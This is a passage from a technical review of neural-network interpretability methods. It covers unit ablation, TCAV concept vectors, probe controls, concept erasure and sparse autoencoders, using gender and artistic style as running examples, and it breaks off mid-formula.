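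Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that an average over all classes hides large losses in individual classes. When they switched off a bed unit in a scene network, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. With 365 classes of equal size, a 50-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 50/365, or 0.14 points.

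The worst-hit of 365 classes will show a sizeable drop by chance, especially with only 200 test pictures per class. Zhou and colleagues therefore also erased random directions, which did less damage to the worst-hit class than erasing single units did. They also used a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's overlap with labelled concepts, which class removing the unit would hurt most. The classifier was right for 39% of the units in networks it had not been trained on, so the concept a unit matches gives some information about what the network uses the unit for.

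The reply does not mean that every selective unit is important. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports only a weak correlation, about −0.22, between a unit's selectivity and the change in accuracy for the class most harmed by removing it. Some selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that removing single units can mislead when several units do the same job, and cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units at all. To test this, they trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results show that networks do not need class-selective units and sometimes work better without them.

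Class selectivity is the wrong measure for emergent concepts, though, because it is defined over the labelled classes, and a concept such as snow can span many of them. Suppose a face-recognition network knows 1,000 people, half of them women, and one unit activates at 1 for every woman and 0 for every man. This unit detects gender perfectly, but its selectivity is only about 0.33 because it responds equally to 500 classes. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not measure selectivity for features, and that their results may not carry over to it.

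### Why many tasks favour separate variables

The removal experiments show that networks use some of their emergent concepts, but they don't explain why training would separate those concepts from one another. A network could learn each scene type from its own mixture of cues. Johnston and Fusi (2023) argue in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* that networks separate concepts because they learn many tasks on the same inputs.

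They call a representation abstract if it keeps a variable separate enough to carry over to new cases. Their example is berries that differ in colour and shape. If a linear classifier trained to tell red from blue using only berries of one shape also works on berries of another shape, the network represents colour abstractly. If each unit responds only to a particular combination of colour and shape, the classifier fails on the new berries.

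Johnston and Fusi created artificial inputs from five underlying variables and scrambled them so thoroughly that a classifier trained on half of the cases failed on the other half. They then trained networks to answer several yes-or-no questions about each input. Every question depended on its own random weighted sum of the five variables, with the answer "yes" if the sum was positive. In a simplified version of their network, the error for one input is

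L = ½ Σ [sign(Ax) − W r(x)]²,

summed over the questions. Here x is the list of underlying variables, A contains the weights that define the questions, and sign(Ax) is the list of right answers, as +1 or −1. The activations of the layer before the output are r(x), and W holds the output weights.

The error is smallest when weighted sums of the activations give the right answers. Ten questions have ten answers, but these all depend on the same five variables, so they vary in only about five independent ways. In general, the answers to P questions about D variables vary in about min(P, D) independent ways. Training strengthens a component of the activations with that many dimensions until it dominates the layer. With one question, the component has one dimension, and the network discards most of the information irrelevant to the answer. When there are more questions than variables, the component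 comes to reflect all the variables.

The simulation results were consistent with this. Once the network had learned to answer eight questions, classifiers trained on half of the cases exceeded 90% accuracy on the other half. After nine questions, a linear readout could recover even the size of a variable on new cases, although the training answers never included it.

Johnston and Fusi made questions that ignored the structure of the variables by dividing the space of cases into a grid and assigning each cell to "yes" or "no" at random. A network trained only on these questions, even many of them, did not separate the original variables. But a network that learned 15 ordinary questions still separated the variables well when it also had to learn 45 random ones.

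Naming one of 365 places resembles answering 365 yes-or-no questions about the same photograph, and snow, trees and beds affect many of the answers. The theory helps to explain why a scene network might represent these features separately. It does not explain why they should have their own units, because Johnston and Fusi's measures give the same result whether a variable is represented by one unit or by a direction across many. It also applies only to variables that affect the answers, so it gives no reason to expect the network to represent a concept that is visible in the pictures but doesn't affect the answers.

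### Instruments in a music-genre network

Musical genre is closer to artistic style than scenes are, because a genre label describes a way of making music that depends on many elements. In *Investigating Auditory Concepts in Deep Neural Networks*, Gautam (2026) trained a transformer to sort recordings by genre and then probed it for instruments, which the genre labels do not name. The probes worked best on the middle layers.

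To test whether the network used this information, Gautam steered it by adding an instrument's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, and observing how the output changed. Adding the guitar direction made the network more likely to classify a recording as rock or metal, mostly for recordings from other genres. Subtracting it had the opposite effect, mostly on recordings that were rock or metal. By comparison, the direction for piano, which belongs to no single genre, had no consistent effect on classical, jazz, or rock and metal.

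The guitar direction does not seem to be just the rock direction. Steering with the guitar direction had almost no effect in the early layers, where the two directions were most alike, and had the strongest effect in later layers. But a direction computed from guitar recordings may also represent other sounds that go with guitars, such as distortion.

By contrast, *AND* (2024), which labels single units in audio networks, finds that these networks tell sounds apart by combining basic acoustic features rather than high-level abstract concepts. It also finds that self-supervised training encourages polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. The two results are compatible if networks represent instruments along directions that don't match any single unit, or if an instrument is closer to a bundle of acoustic features than to an abstract concept.

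### Selective units in untrained networks

If selective units exist before training, the task cannot produce them. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) reports face-selective units in networks with random weights. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 out of 43,264 units, or 0.58%, responded significantly more to faces than to other pictures. That is too many to be false positives, since a significance threshold of 0.001 would produce about 43 at most.

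However, the count treats every position of a filter as a separate unit, and the preference differed between positions of the same filter. A filter that detected faces would respond to them wherever they appeared, so these preferences may instead reflect where light and dark areas fall in the face pictures.

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity …*, used a stricter test. A unit had to respond much more strongly to faces than to each of five other kinds of picture, and the preference had to hold on a second set of images. They did the same for bodies and scenes. None of 20 untrained networks met the standard across the three categories. Some units met a lower threshold, but their preference did not hold consistently on new pictures. Trained networks reliably passed the test, including one trained only on ImageNet's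 classes.

Random weights can therefore produce weak preferences, but robust detectors seem to require training. Even in trained networks, Dipani and Ratan Murty found very different units when they used different sets of pictures to look for them. The face units also showed a larger difference between human and animal faces than the human brain does, and the body units were unusually sensitive to visible limbs. A unit that passes a test for gender could likewise depend on a few surface cues, such as hair length.

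### Predictions for gender and style

If the hypothesis is right, gender should be prominent in a face-recognition network. A person's gender rarely changes between photographs, so it helps the network recognize every identity by ruling out about half of the candidates. By Johnston and Fusi's argument, the network should therefore represent gender separately, though not necessarily in a single unit. Removing that representation should mainly harm the recognition of people who closely resemble someone of the other gender, and an average over all identities could hide much of the damage.

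Gender helps a scene network much less, because it is relevant to only a few categories, such as beauty salons. Such a network should form units for people more readily than units for women. Object classifiers fall in between, since gender may help them identify clothing but not lamps. Networks that learn from captions or predict text should represent gender more clearly, because the words they must match or produce often depend on it.

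Representations of artistic style should be less common. An object classifier must label a dog the same way in a photograph and a watercolour, and its training data contains few watercolours. Its training encourages it to learn textures and colours, which are components of style, but does little to encourage it to represent style separately from content. Training does encourage this separation in a network that identifies painters, and in an image generator that must draw any subject in whatever style the user requests.

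These predictions concern well-separated concepts that the network uses. Decoding style from an object classifier with a probe would not contradict them, since probes can read textures and colours even from untrained networks. It would be harder to reconcile the hypothesis with a style direction that carried over to new subjects and appeared only after the network was trained solely to name objects in photographs.

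## Concepts as directions across many units

As the earlier toy network showed, a probe can decode a concept from a layer even if the concept has no unit of its own. A variant of that network makes it possible to calculate how much each unit reveals. Suppose that each photograph in a collection shows one person. Let g be 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, let h be 1 indoors and −1 outdoors, and let all four combinations be equally common. One layer has two units, which can take negative values:

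u₁ = (g + h)/√2 and u₂ = (g − h)/√2

| Photograph | g | h | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, indoors | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Woman, outdoors | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Man, indoors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Man, outdoors | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Each unit's correlation with g is 1/√2, so each explains half of g's variance (the correlation squared). The sum of the units, divided by √2, equals g.

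In a larger layer, single units can carry far less information about a concept. If a network spreads g evenly over 256 uncorrelated units, each unit explains only 1/256 of g's variance, or about 0.4%, but the right weighted sum of the units still recovers g perfectly. A search that examines one unit at a time would miss the concept. Bau and colleagues' rotation test showed that single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do, but a network could still spread some concepts, perhaps including gender, across many units.

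### From probes to concept activation vectors

A linear probe learns the right weighted sum from labelled examples and predicts "woman" if that sum plus a constant is positive. Its weights define a direction in the layer. In the two-unit example, equal weights on both units give perfect accuracy.

High accuracy shows only that the concept is decodable. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a way to test whether the network's output is sensitive to the concept's direction. The researcher first collects pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the concept's examples. It is scaled here to length 1.

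The next step is to choose one of the network's classes, such as "apron", and ask how its score h_apron changes if the activations a move a tiny distance along v. This rate of change is the directional derivative:

S = lim (ε→0) [h_apron(a + εv) − h_apron(a)] / ε = ∇h_apron(a) · v

The gradient ∇h_apron(a) lists how fast the apron score rises with each unit's activation. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of apron photographs for which S is positive.

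In the two-unit layer, the photographs of women lie at (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), and those of men at the opposite points, so v is (0.71, 0.71). Suppose that four photographs of aprons have the following gradients:

| Apron photograph | Gradient for u₁ | Gradient for u₂ | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.28 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.28 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. That score means little by itself, because the direction (0.71, −0.71), which is unrelated to g, also scores 0.75 on these photographs.

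Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard the concept unless a t-test shows that its average TCAV score differs from 0.5. For zebra photographs, this test removed some misleadingly high scores for "dotted".

### The apron result

Kim and colleagues applied the method to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two classifiers trained to name the objects in photographs. The training labels included "apron" but not gender, yet the "female" direction was highly relevant to the "apron" class.

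This result comes from a relative version of the method, which separates a concept's pictures from those of competing concepts instead of from random pictures. The choice matters for gender because many random photographs show nobody. Photographs of women differ from them mainly in containing a person, so the vector from that comparison might represent "person" instead of "woman".

The apron result is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because TCAV measures how the activations affect the network's answer. It suggests that a network trained only on object names can learn something related to gender and be sensitive to it when recognising objects. Kim and colleagues also tested the method on networks trained on pictures with printed captions, some of which were wrong. The TCAV scores closely tracked how much each network relied on the picture and how much on the caption.

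However, the result does not show that either classifier has a gender unit, since v can put weight on every unit in the layer. It also does not show how much gender matters. The TCAV score counts only the signs of the derivatives, so it would be 1 even if a step along v raised every apron photograph's score by only a tiny amount. The score does not measure how many aprons the network would miss without the direction.

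The direction may also stand for something other than gender. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, which the researchers suggest may relate to a CEO's suit or tie. Part of the "female" vector's effect could similarly come from long hair or kitchens.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A powerful enough probe can learn a concept from its own training examples, even if the network does little to represent it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this using probes for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Nothing about language predicts these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which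 tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

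*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same random tag, so memorisation is the best strategy. The control still measures how much a probe can memorise, but it is a poor model of an uninformative layer. The equivalent control for gender in photographs would be to give each person a random label. A simpler protection against memorisation is to test the probe only on people it has not seen.

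### Probes that read a correlate

Neither precaution helps if the probe detects something correlated with the concept instead of the concept itself. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* reports that in one widely used set of parliamentarians' portraits, very few men have long hair and almost no light-skinned women have short hair. If 90% of the women and 10% of the men in a collection have long hair, a probe that detects only hair length will classify gender with 90% accuracy, even for people who weren't in its training data.

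A control can test whether a probe relies only on a suspected correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state of a language model will succeed. Transplants succeed more often with states from early in the model's written reasoning, so a probe could do well using only a state's position. The control shuffles the success labels among states from the same position. A probe that used only position would do equally well on real and shuffled labels, but all 50 main probes did better on the real ones. For gender, a researcher could shuffle the labels among people with the same hair length.

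Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show that a correlation in the test data can make a network seem to rely on a feature absent from its training data. They added one such feature, a microscope lens, to the pictures used to test a skin-cancer classifier. The more often the lens appeared with melanoma in the test pictures, the more importance a linear probe assigned to it in the network's last layers, up to 12% of the total for all the concepts tested. Their own method divides a layer's variance among all the concepts at once, with any shared part going to the strongest contributor, and it assigned the lens less than 1%.

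Rane and colleagues also examined two networks trained on brain scans. A probe ranked sex highly in both, but the probe alone could not distinguish the network that relied on sex from the one that apparently did not. The first network estimated a person's age. Its average errors on a matched set and on test data chosen to depart from the usual pattern for sex differed by only 0.002 years, so it did not appear to use sex. The second network identified binge drinkers with 60.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. When the researchers retrained it on data in which sex and drinking did not correlate, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so most of its advantage over chance had depended on sex.

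### Erasing a direction

A researcher can test for use by deleting the direction and measuring what the network loses. If v has length 1, the deletion is

a′ = a − (a · v)v

In the two-unit layer, deleting the direction for g leaves (h/√2, −h/√2). All the information about h survives and none about g.

In a real layer, other directions often still reveal the concept after the first deletion. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore train a new probe on what is left, delete its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions, because any large deletion may do damage. They tested BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context:

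| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions deleted | Word prediction before | After deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

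A probe could identify the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, but deleting this information did not hurt BERT's word prediction. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was not clearly related to how much deletion hurt prediction. In these tests, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When that word was hidden, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase-start information lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 for deleting random directions. Whether a network uses a concept can therefore depend on the task.

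Erasure can be imprecise because it relies on probes to choose which directions to delete. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that a probe gives some weight to features other than its concept, even in a setting designed to help it find the right ones. Deleting a "gender" direction may therefore also delete some information about hair length, and the loss of either could explain a drop in performance.

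Elazar and colleagues check whether deleting a property also removes other useful information. They give the property back to the model as an extra input and retrain the final step. If performance recovers, restoring the property is enough to repair the damage. Performance recovered fully for broad parts of speech, reaching 97.3%. For grammatical relations between words, which took 738 deletions, it reached only 73.8%, so the procedure had removed other useful information.

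### Changing the picture instead

Erasure changes the network's activations. The alternative is to change the concept in the input and leave everything else alone. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a network's output f as

E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

Here E is an average over images, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the concept instead of selecting images that happen to have it.

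Researchers trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In its training pictures, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Changing a bar's colour had no effect on the network's prediction, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible.

Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between colour and class. If most of the green examples are vertical bars, the "green" vector will point partly towards "vertical", and a step along it will raise the score for vertical bars. The apron result may have a similar explanation. If photographs of women contain more domestic scenes than the comparison photographs, a "female" vector may point partly towards kitchens.

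For a classifier of doctors, Goyal and colleagues suggest replacing each male doctor in a photograph with a woman dressed and positioned the same way. Such pairs are hard to photograph, but they can be generated. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* describes a system that generates rows of faces in which one attribute varies, such as hair length or skin tone. Because the generator may change other attributes too, people then label what each face shows. Tests on ordinary portraits had suggested that errors in gender classification depended on gender and skin colour. In tests on the generated faces, errors seemed to depend on gender, hair length, age and facial hair.

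It is not obvious what to hold constant when varying gender. An experimenter who keeps hair, make-up, clothing and face shape constant has almost nothing visible left to change. This choice therefore partly determines what "gender" means in the result. For artistic style, the natural comparison is the same scene painted in two styles, although labels such as "Baroque" also depend on subject matter.

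### How stable concept vectors are

The vector for a concept depends on the pictures used to find it. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, show that it can depend strongly on the pictures that don't show the concept, which researchers often choose rather arbitrarily. Even when those pictures come from the same source, each random sample gives a slightly different vector.

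Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a concept activation vector is inversely proportional to the number of random examples used to compute it. They confirmed this in networks for images, text and tabular data, and one of the vectors they tested was for "female" in a network that predicts income.

The TCAV score often does not settle in the same way. If S is close to zero for some photographs, a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of S, which changes the score. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a concept might score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They recommend using many random examples to estimate the vector and averaging over many runs to estimate the score.

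Even with more data, TCAV scores can mislead when concepts are correlated. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, generated simple pictures of coloured, patterned shapes so that they knew which concepts each class depended on. In one set, only triangles could be red. The network recognised all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, whatever their colour, so it probably did not rely on red. Yet "red" received a high TCAV score for that class because the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were similar.

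Scores can also conflict between layers. Linear classifiers identified crosses with over 93% accuracy in every layer of one of these networks, but by TCAV's measure, crosses counted for a class in one layer and against it in another. In a standard ImageNet classifier, the layers mostly agreed but disagreed considerably for 14% of concept-class combinations. A score for "female" or "Impressionist" from a single layer is therefore weak evidence.

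### Where a concept is and what it means

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for a part of a network to represent a concept. The part must activate for instances of the concept, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. A part can be a combination of units, so a direction qualifies if it meets both conditions.

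Freiesleben accepts TCAV results such as the apron finding as evidence that networks learn some human concepts. Networks probably also learn concepts that people do not use, because noise too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. But Freiesleben finds little evidence that single units represent human concepts. Even the best example units in *Network Dissection* overlap with their concepts by only about 30%, one network has up to 37 units for "airplane", and removing a unit usually does limited damage.

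This is a good argument against each concept having its own unit, but a weaker argument that concepts are spread over a whole layer, because a small group of units can carry much of a concept without carrying all of it. The tree units in Bau and colleagues' image generator are an example.

The ambiguity that Räz described with the plane and the shiny tube affects directions as well as units. In Freiesleben's example, if basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, the "basketball" vector may represent "orange". Kim and colleagues made some of their vectors from just 30 pictures of each concept. Calling a direction "woman" therefore "requires human interpretation", as Räz puts it. Sparse autoencoders find directions without a list of concepts, but someone still has to name those directions.

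Räz suggests looking for the same concept with several independent methods. Agreement between the methods is reassuring only if they would fail for different reasons. Two methods that rely on the same photographs of long-haired women, for example, could give a direction the same wrong label. Räz also recommends synthetic data, which gives researchers more control over what a concept's examples have in common. They can generate faces in which hair length varies separately from perceived gender, then test which of the two a direction follows.

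Such tests can rule out rival descriptions one at a time, but never all of them. The remaining doubt may not matter much for gender in photographs, because the label is based on how a person looks to an observer. A direction that matched observers' judgments across every combination of hair, clothing and facial features would match the concept as closely as the label can define it. Labels for artistic schools also depend on when and where a painter worked, which may not be visible in the painting, so even an excellent style direction could match only part of what "Impressionist" means.

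## Sparse features and whether they beat random baselines

A probe can find a concept only if someone has thought of it beforehand and collected labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder does not need labelled examples. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers name the directions afterwards, so one could turn out to follow gender or Impressionism without anyone having specified that concept in advance.

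### Superposition

The method starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a layer can represent more concepts than it has units, as long as only a few concepts are present at once. Suppose a layer with two units represents three concepts along directions 120 degrees apart, with "woman" at (0.5, 0.87), "watercolour" at (0.5, −0.87) and "dog" at (−1, 0). To read a concept, one multiplies each unit's activation by the matching number in the concept's direction and adds the products.

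| Concepts in the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | "Woman" reading | "Watercolour" reading | "Dog" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Watercolour | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Dog | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Woman, watercolour | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a picture contains one concept, only that concept has a positive reading, so ignoring negative readings gives the right answer. When two are present, both of their readings fall by half, and when all three are present, the activations cancel out. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes this interference as the trade-off for fitting in extra concepts. Another drawback is that units become polysemantic. Unit 1 has the same activation for a woman as for a watercolour, so its activation doesn't distinguish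 them. Unit 2 has different activations for the two, but its activation for a watercolour of a woman is 0, the same as for a dog. Layers with thousands of units can fit a great many almost perpendicular directions, which keeps the interference small.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds and names features

The encoder turns a layer's activations x into a code z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that code:

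z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code has one number for each item on the list, and the list is usually many times longer than x. Each column of W_dec is one item, a direction in the layer, and these directions are the sparse features. Training adjusts both W matrices and both b vectors to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the numbers in the code, which penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common variant called TopK instead keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero.

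This formula has no term for meaning, so the autoencoder can learn the wrong features. In the toy layer, a watercolour of a woman has activations (1, 0). The features "woman" and "watercolour", each at strength 1, rebuild these activations exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along (1, 0) also rebuilds them exactly, with a penalty of only λ. If such pictures are common, the autoencoder may therefore learn "woman in watercolour" as one feature.

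A single concept can also be spread across several features. In feature splitting, several narrower features each cover part of the concept. In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some cases it should cover, and specialised features activate instead. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may stay inactive on "lion" if "lion" has its own feature. A "woman" feature could similarly stay inactive on brides.

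Researchers usually name a feature the way they name a unit, by describing what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) instead picks names for CLIP's sparse features from a large vocabulary, using CLIP's own representations of the words. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that a label based on the strongest examples describes when a feature is active, not what it changes in the model's computation.

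Steering tests a feature's effect by forcing the feature to a high value. In the best-known case, which Grindrod recounts, researchers raised a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the language model Claude until Claude talked only about the bridge and identified itself as the bridge. But noticeable effects require values that the feature would not normally reach, and steering often breaks the model.

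Switching a feature off tests its effect without setting it to an unnatural value. Liu and Deng found that about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 language models have directions that favour a coherent group of words. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they switched off samples of such features and measured the change in the model's score for each feature's top word. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, the change was larger than for a feature of matched size without such a word group. At least some sparse features therefore have the effect expected from their directions.

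### Features built from random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested the method on artificial data built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each example by adding up about 20 of them, using some directions often and others very rarely. Four kinds of sparse autoencoder each captured about 71% of the variance in these data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. A sparse autoencoder could therefore easily miss a concept that is rare in its training pictures, as Impressionism is in most photograph collections.

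For real activations nobody knows the right answer, so Korznikov and colleagues built baselines that could learn only in part. One kept its feature directions fixed at random values, another kept them close to a random start, and another had random encoder weights. They trained these and ordinary sparse autoencoders, with 73,728 features each, on a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The results for one common type were:

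| | Variance captured | Concept predicted from one feature | Targeted editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 in the prediction column. An edit succeeds if it changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and leaves others alone, such as the language Parisians speak. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model label 200 features of each kind and predict from each label which new texts would activate the feature. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained version and 88% for the version with directions near a random start.

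Random features can predict a concept well partly because there are so many to choose from. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each of 73,728 features was active on each portrait. With 16 portraits, the chance that a given feature was active on every portrait of a woman and no others would be 1 in 65,536, so about one feature would look like a perfect "woman" detector.

No single baseline matched the trained autoencoders on every measure, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match them is too strong. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance captured, 21 of 30 for prediction and 20 of 30 for editing.

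The most successful baseline could also learn a good deal. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random start (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real concept's direction, while two random directions in a layer of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The results still support the narrower conclusion that a high score on these measures is not enough to show that a feature is real. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of sparse autoencoders as such.

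In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap in DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that activated it, found the smallest category containing them all, and calculated what share of that category's classes were on the list. Of 491,520 sparse features, 479 covered more than 99% of their category, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors and none of the network's 61,440 original units.

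A feature that responds to a single class automatically gets a perfect score, which makes the count harder to interpret. But in the layer that Olson and colleagues examined most closely, 90 features each covered several classes perfectly, including features for whales, woodwind instruments and warships. The 479 features are only about 0.1% of the total, and random vectors are an easier baseline to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' partly trained autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues also compared sparse features from trained and random autoencoders in CLIP by eye. In two of the four layers, some trained features had clearer themes, but many in the other two were ambiguous.

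### Features in untrained networks

A sparse autoencoder can also find interpretable features in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and used the labels to judge new examples. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores were close to chance only when the researchers replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred.

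One explanation is that a random network passes on structure already present in its input. Heap and colleagues also found a difference not reflected in the scores: features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific word fragments at every depth, while those in trained networks tended to respond to a wider range in later layers. They cite earlier studies of a one-layer language model and of networks trained on chess games, where features from trained networks were clearly better. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the automatic labelling.

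The problem is probably worse for style than for gender. Hermann and Lampinen decoded colour and texture from untrained image networks, so a sparse autoencoder could produce an "Impressionism" feature that reflects only the colours and brushwork in the pictures rather than anything the network learned.

### Different seeds, different features

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If the features were the network's own, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed and paired their features to maximize total similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions. For autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. For the much smaller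 Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and across nine runs about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run.

Many of the unshared features had good labels, so a feature can be interpretable without being reproducible. The autoencoders trained with the penalty in the formula above were more consistent than the TopK ones. Longer lists of features reduced the overlap.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The average is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figure, because the studies used different models and feature lists of different lengths, and Gerasimov and colleagues matched features only by their decoder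 directions.

The unstable features mattered less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing them did little harm, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. They were also more superficial, with 38.9% of their automatic labels mentioning a substring, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

Together, though, the unstable features spanned much the same region of the layer in every run, so they were not just noise. Each run seems to produce a different set of features for that region, just as the same plane can be described with different pairs of axes. If a "woman" feature appears in one run but not the next, both runs may still contain information about gender, spread over different features. In that case gender is decodable in both, but the particular direction labelled "woman" depends on the random seed.

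### Checking features against human labels

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared sparse features from CLIP and DINOv2 with labels that people had given to photographs. One collection labels 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped belly, and the other is COCO, with 80 kinds of object. For each label, the researchers treated a feature as a yes-or-no detector and calculated

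F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

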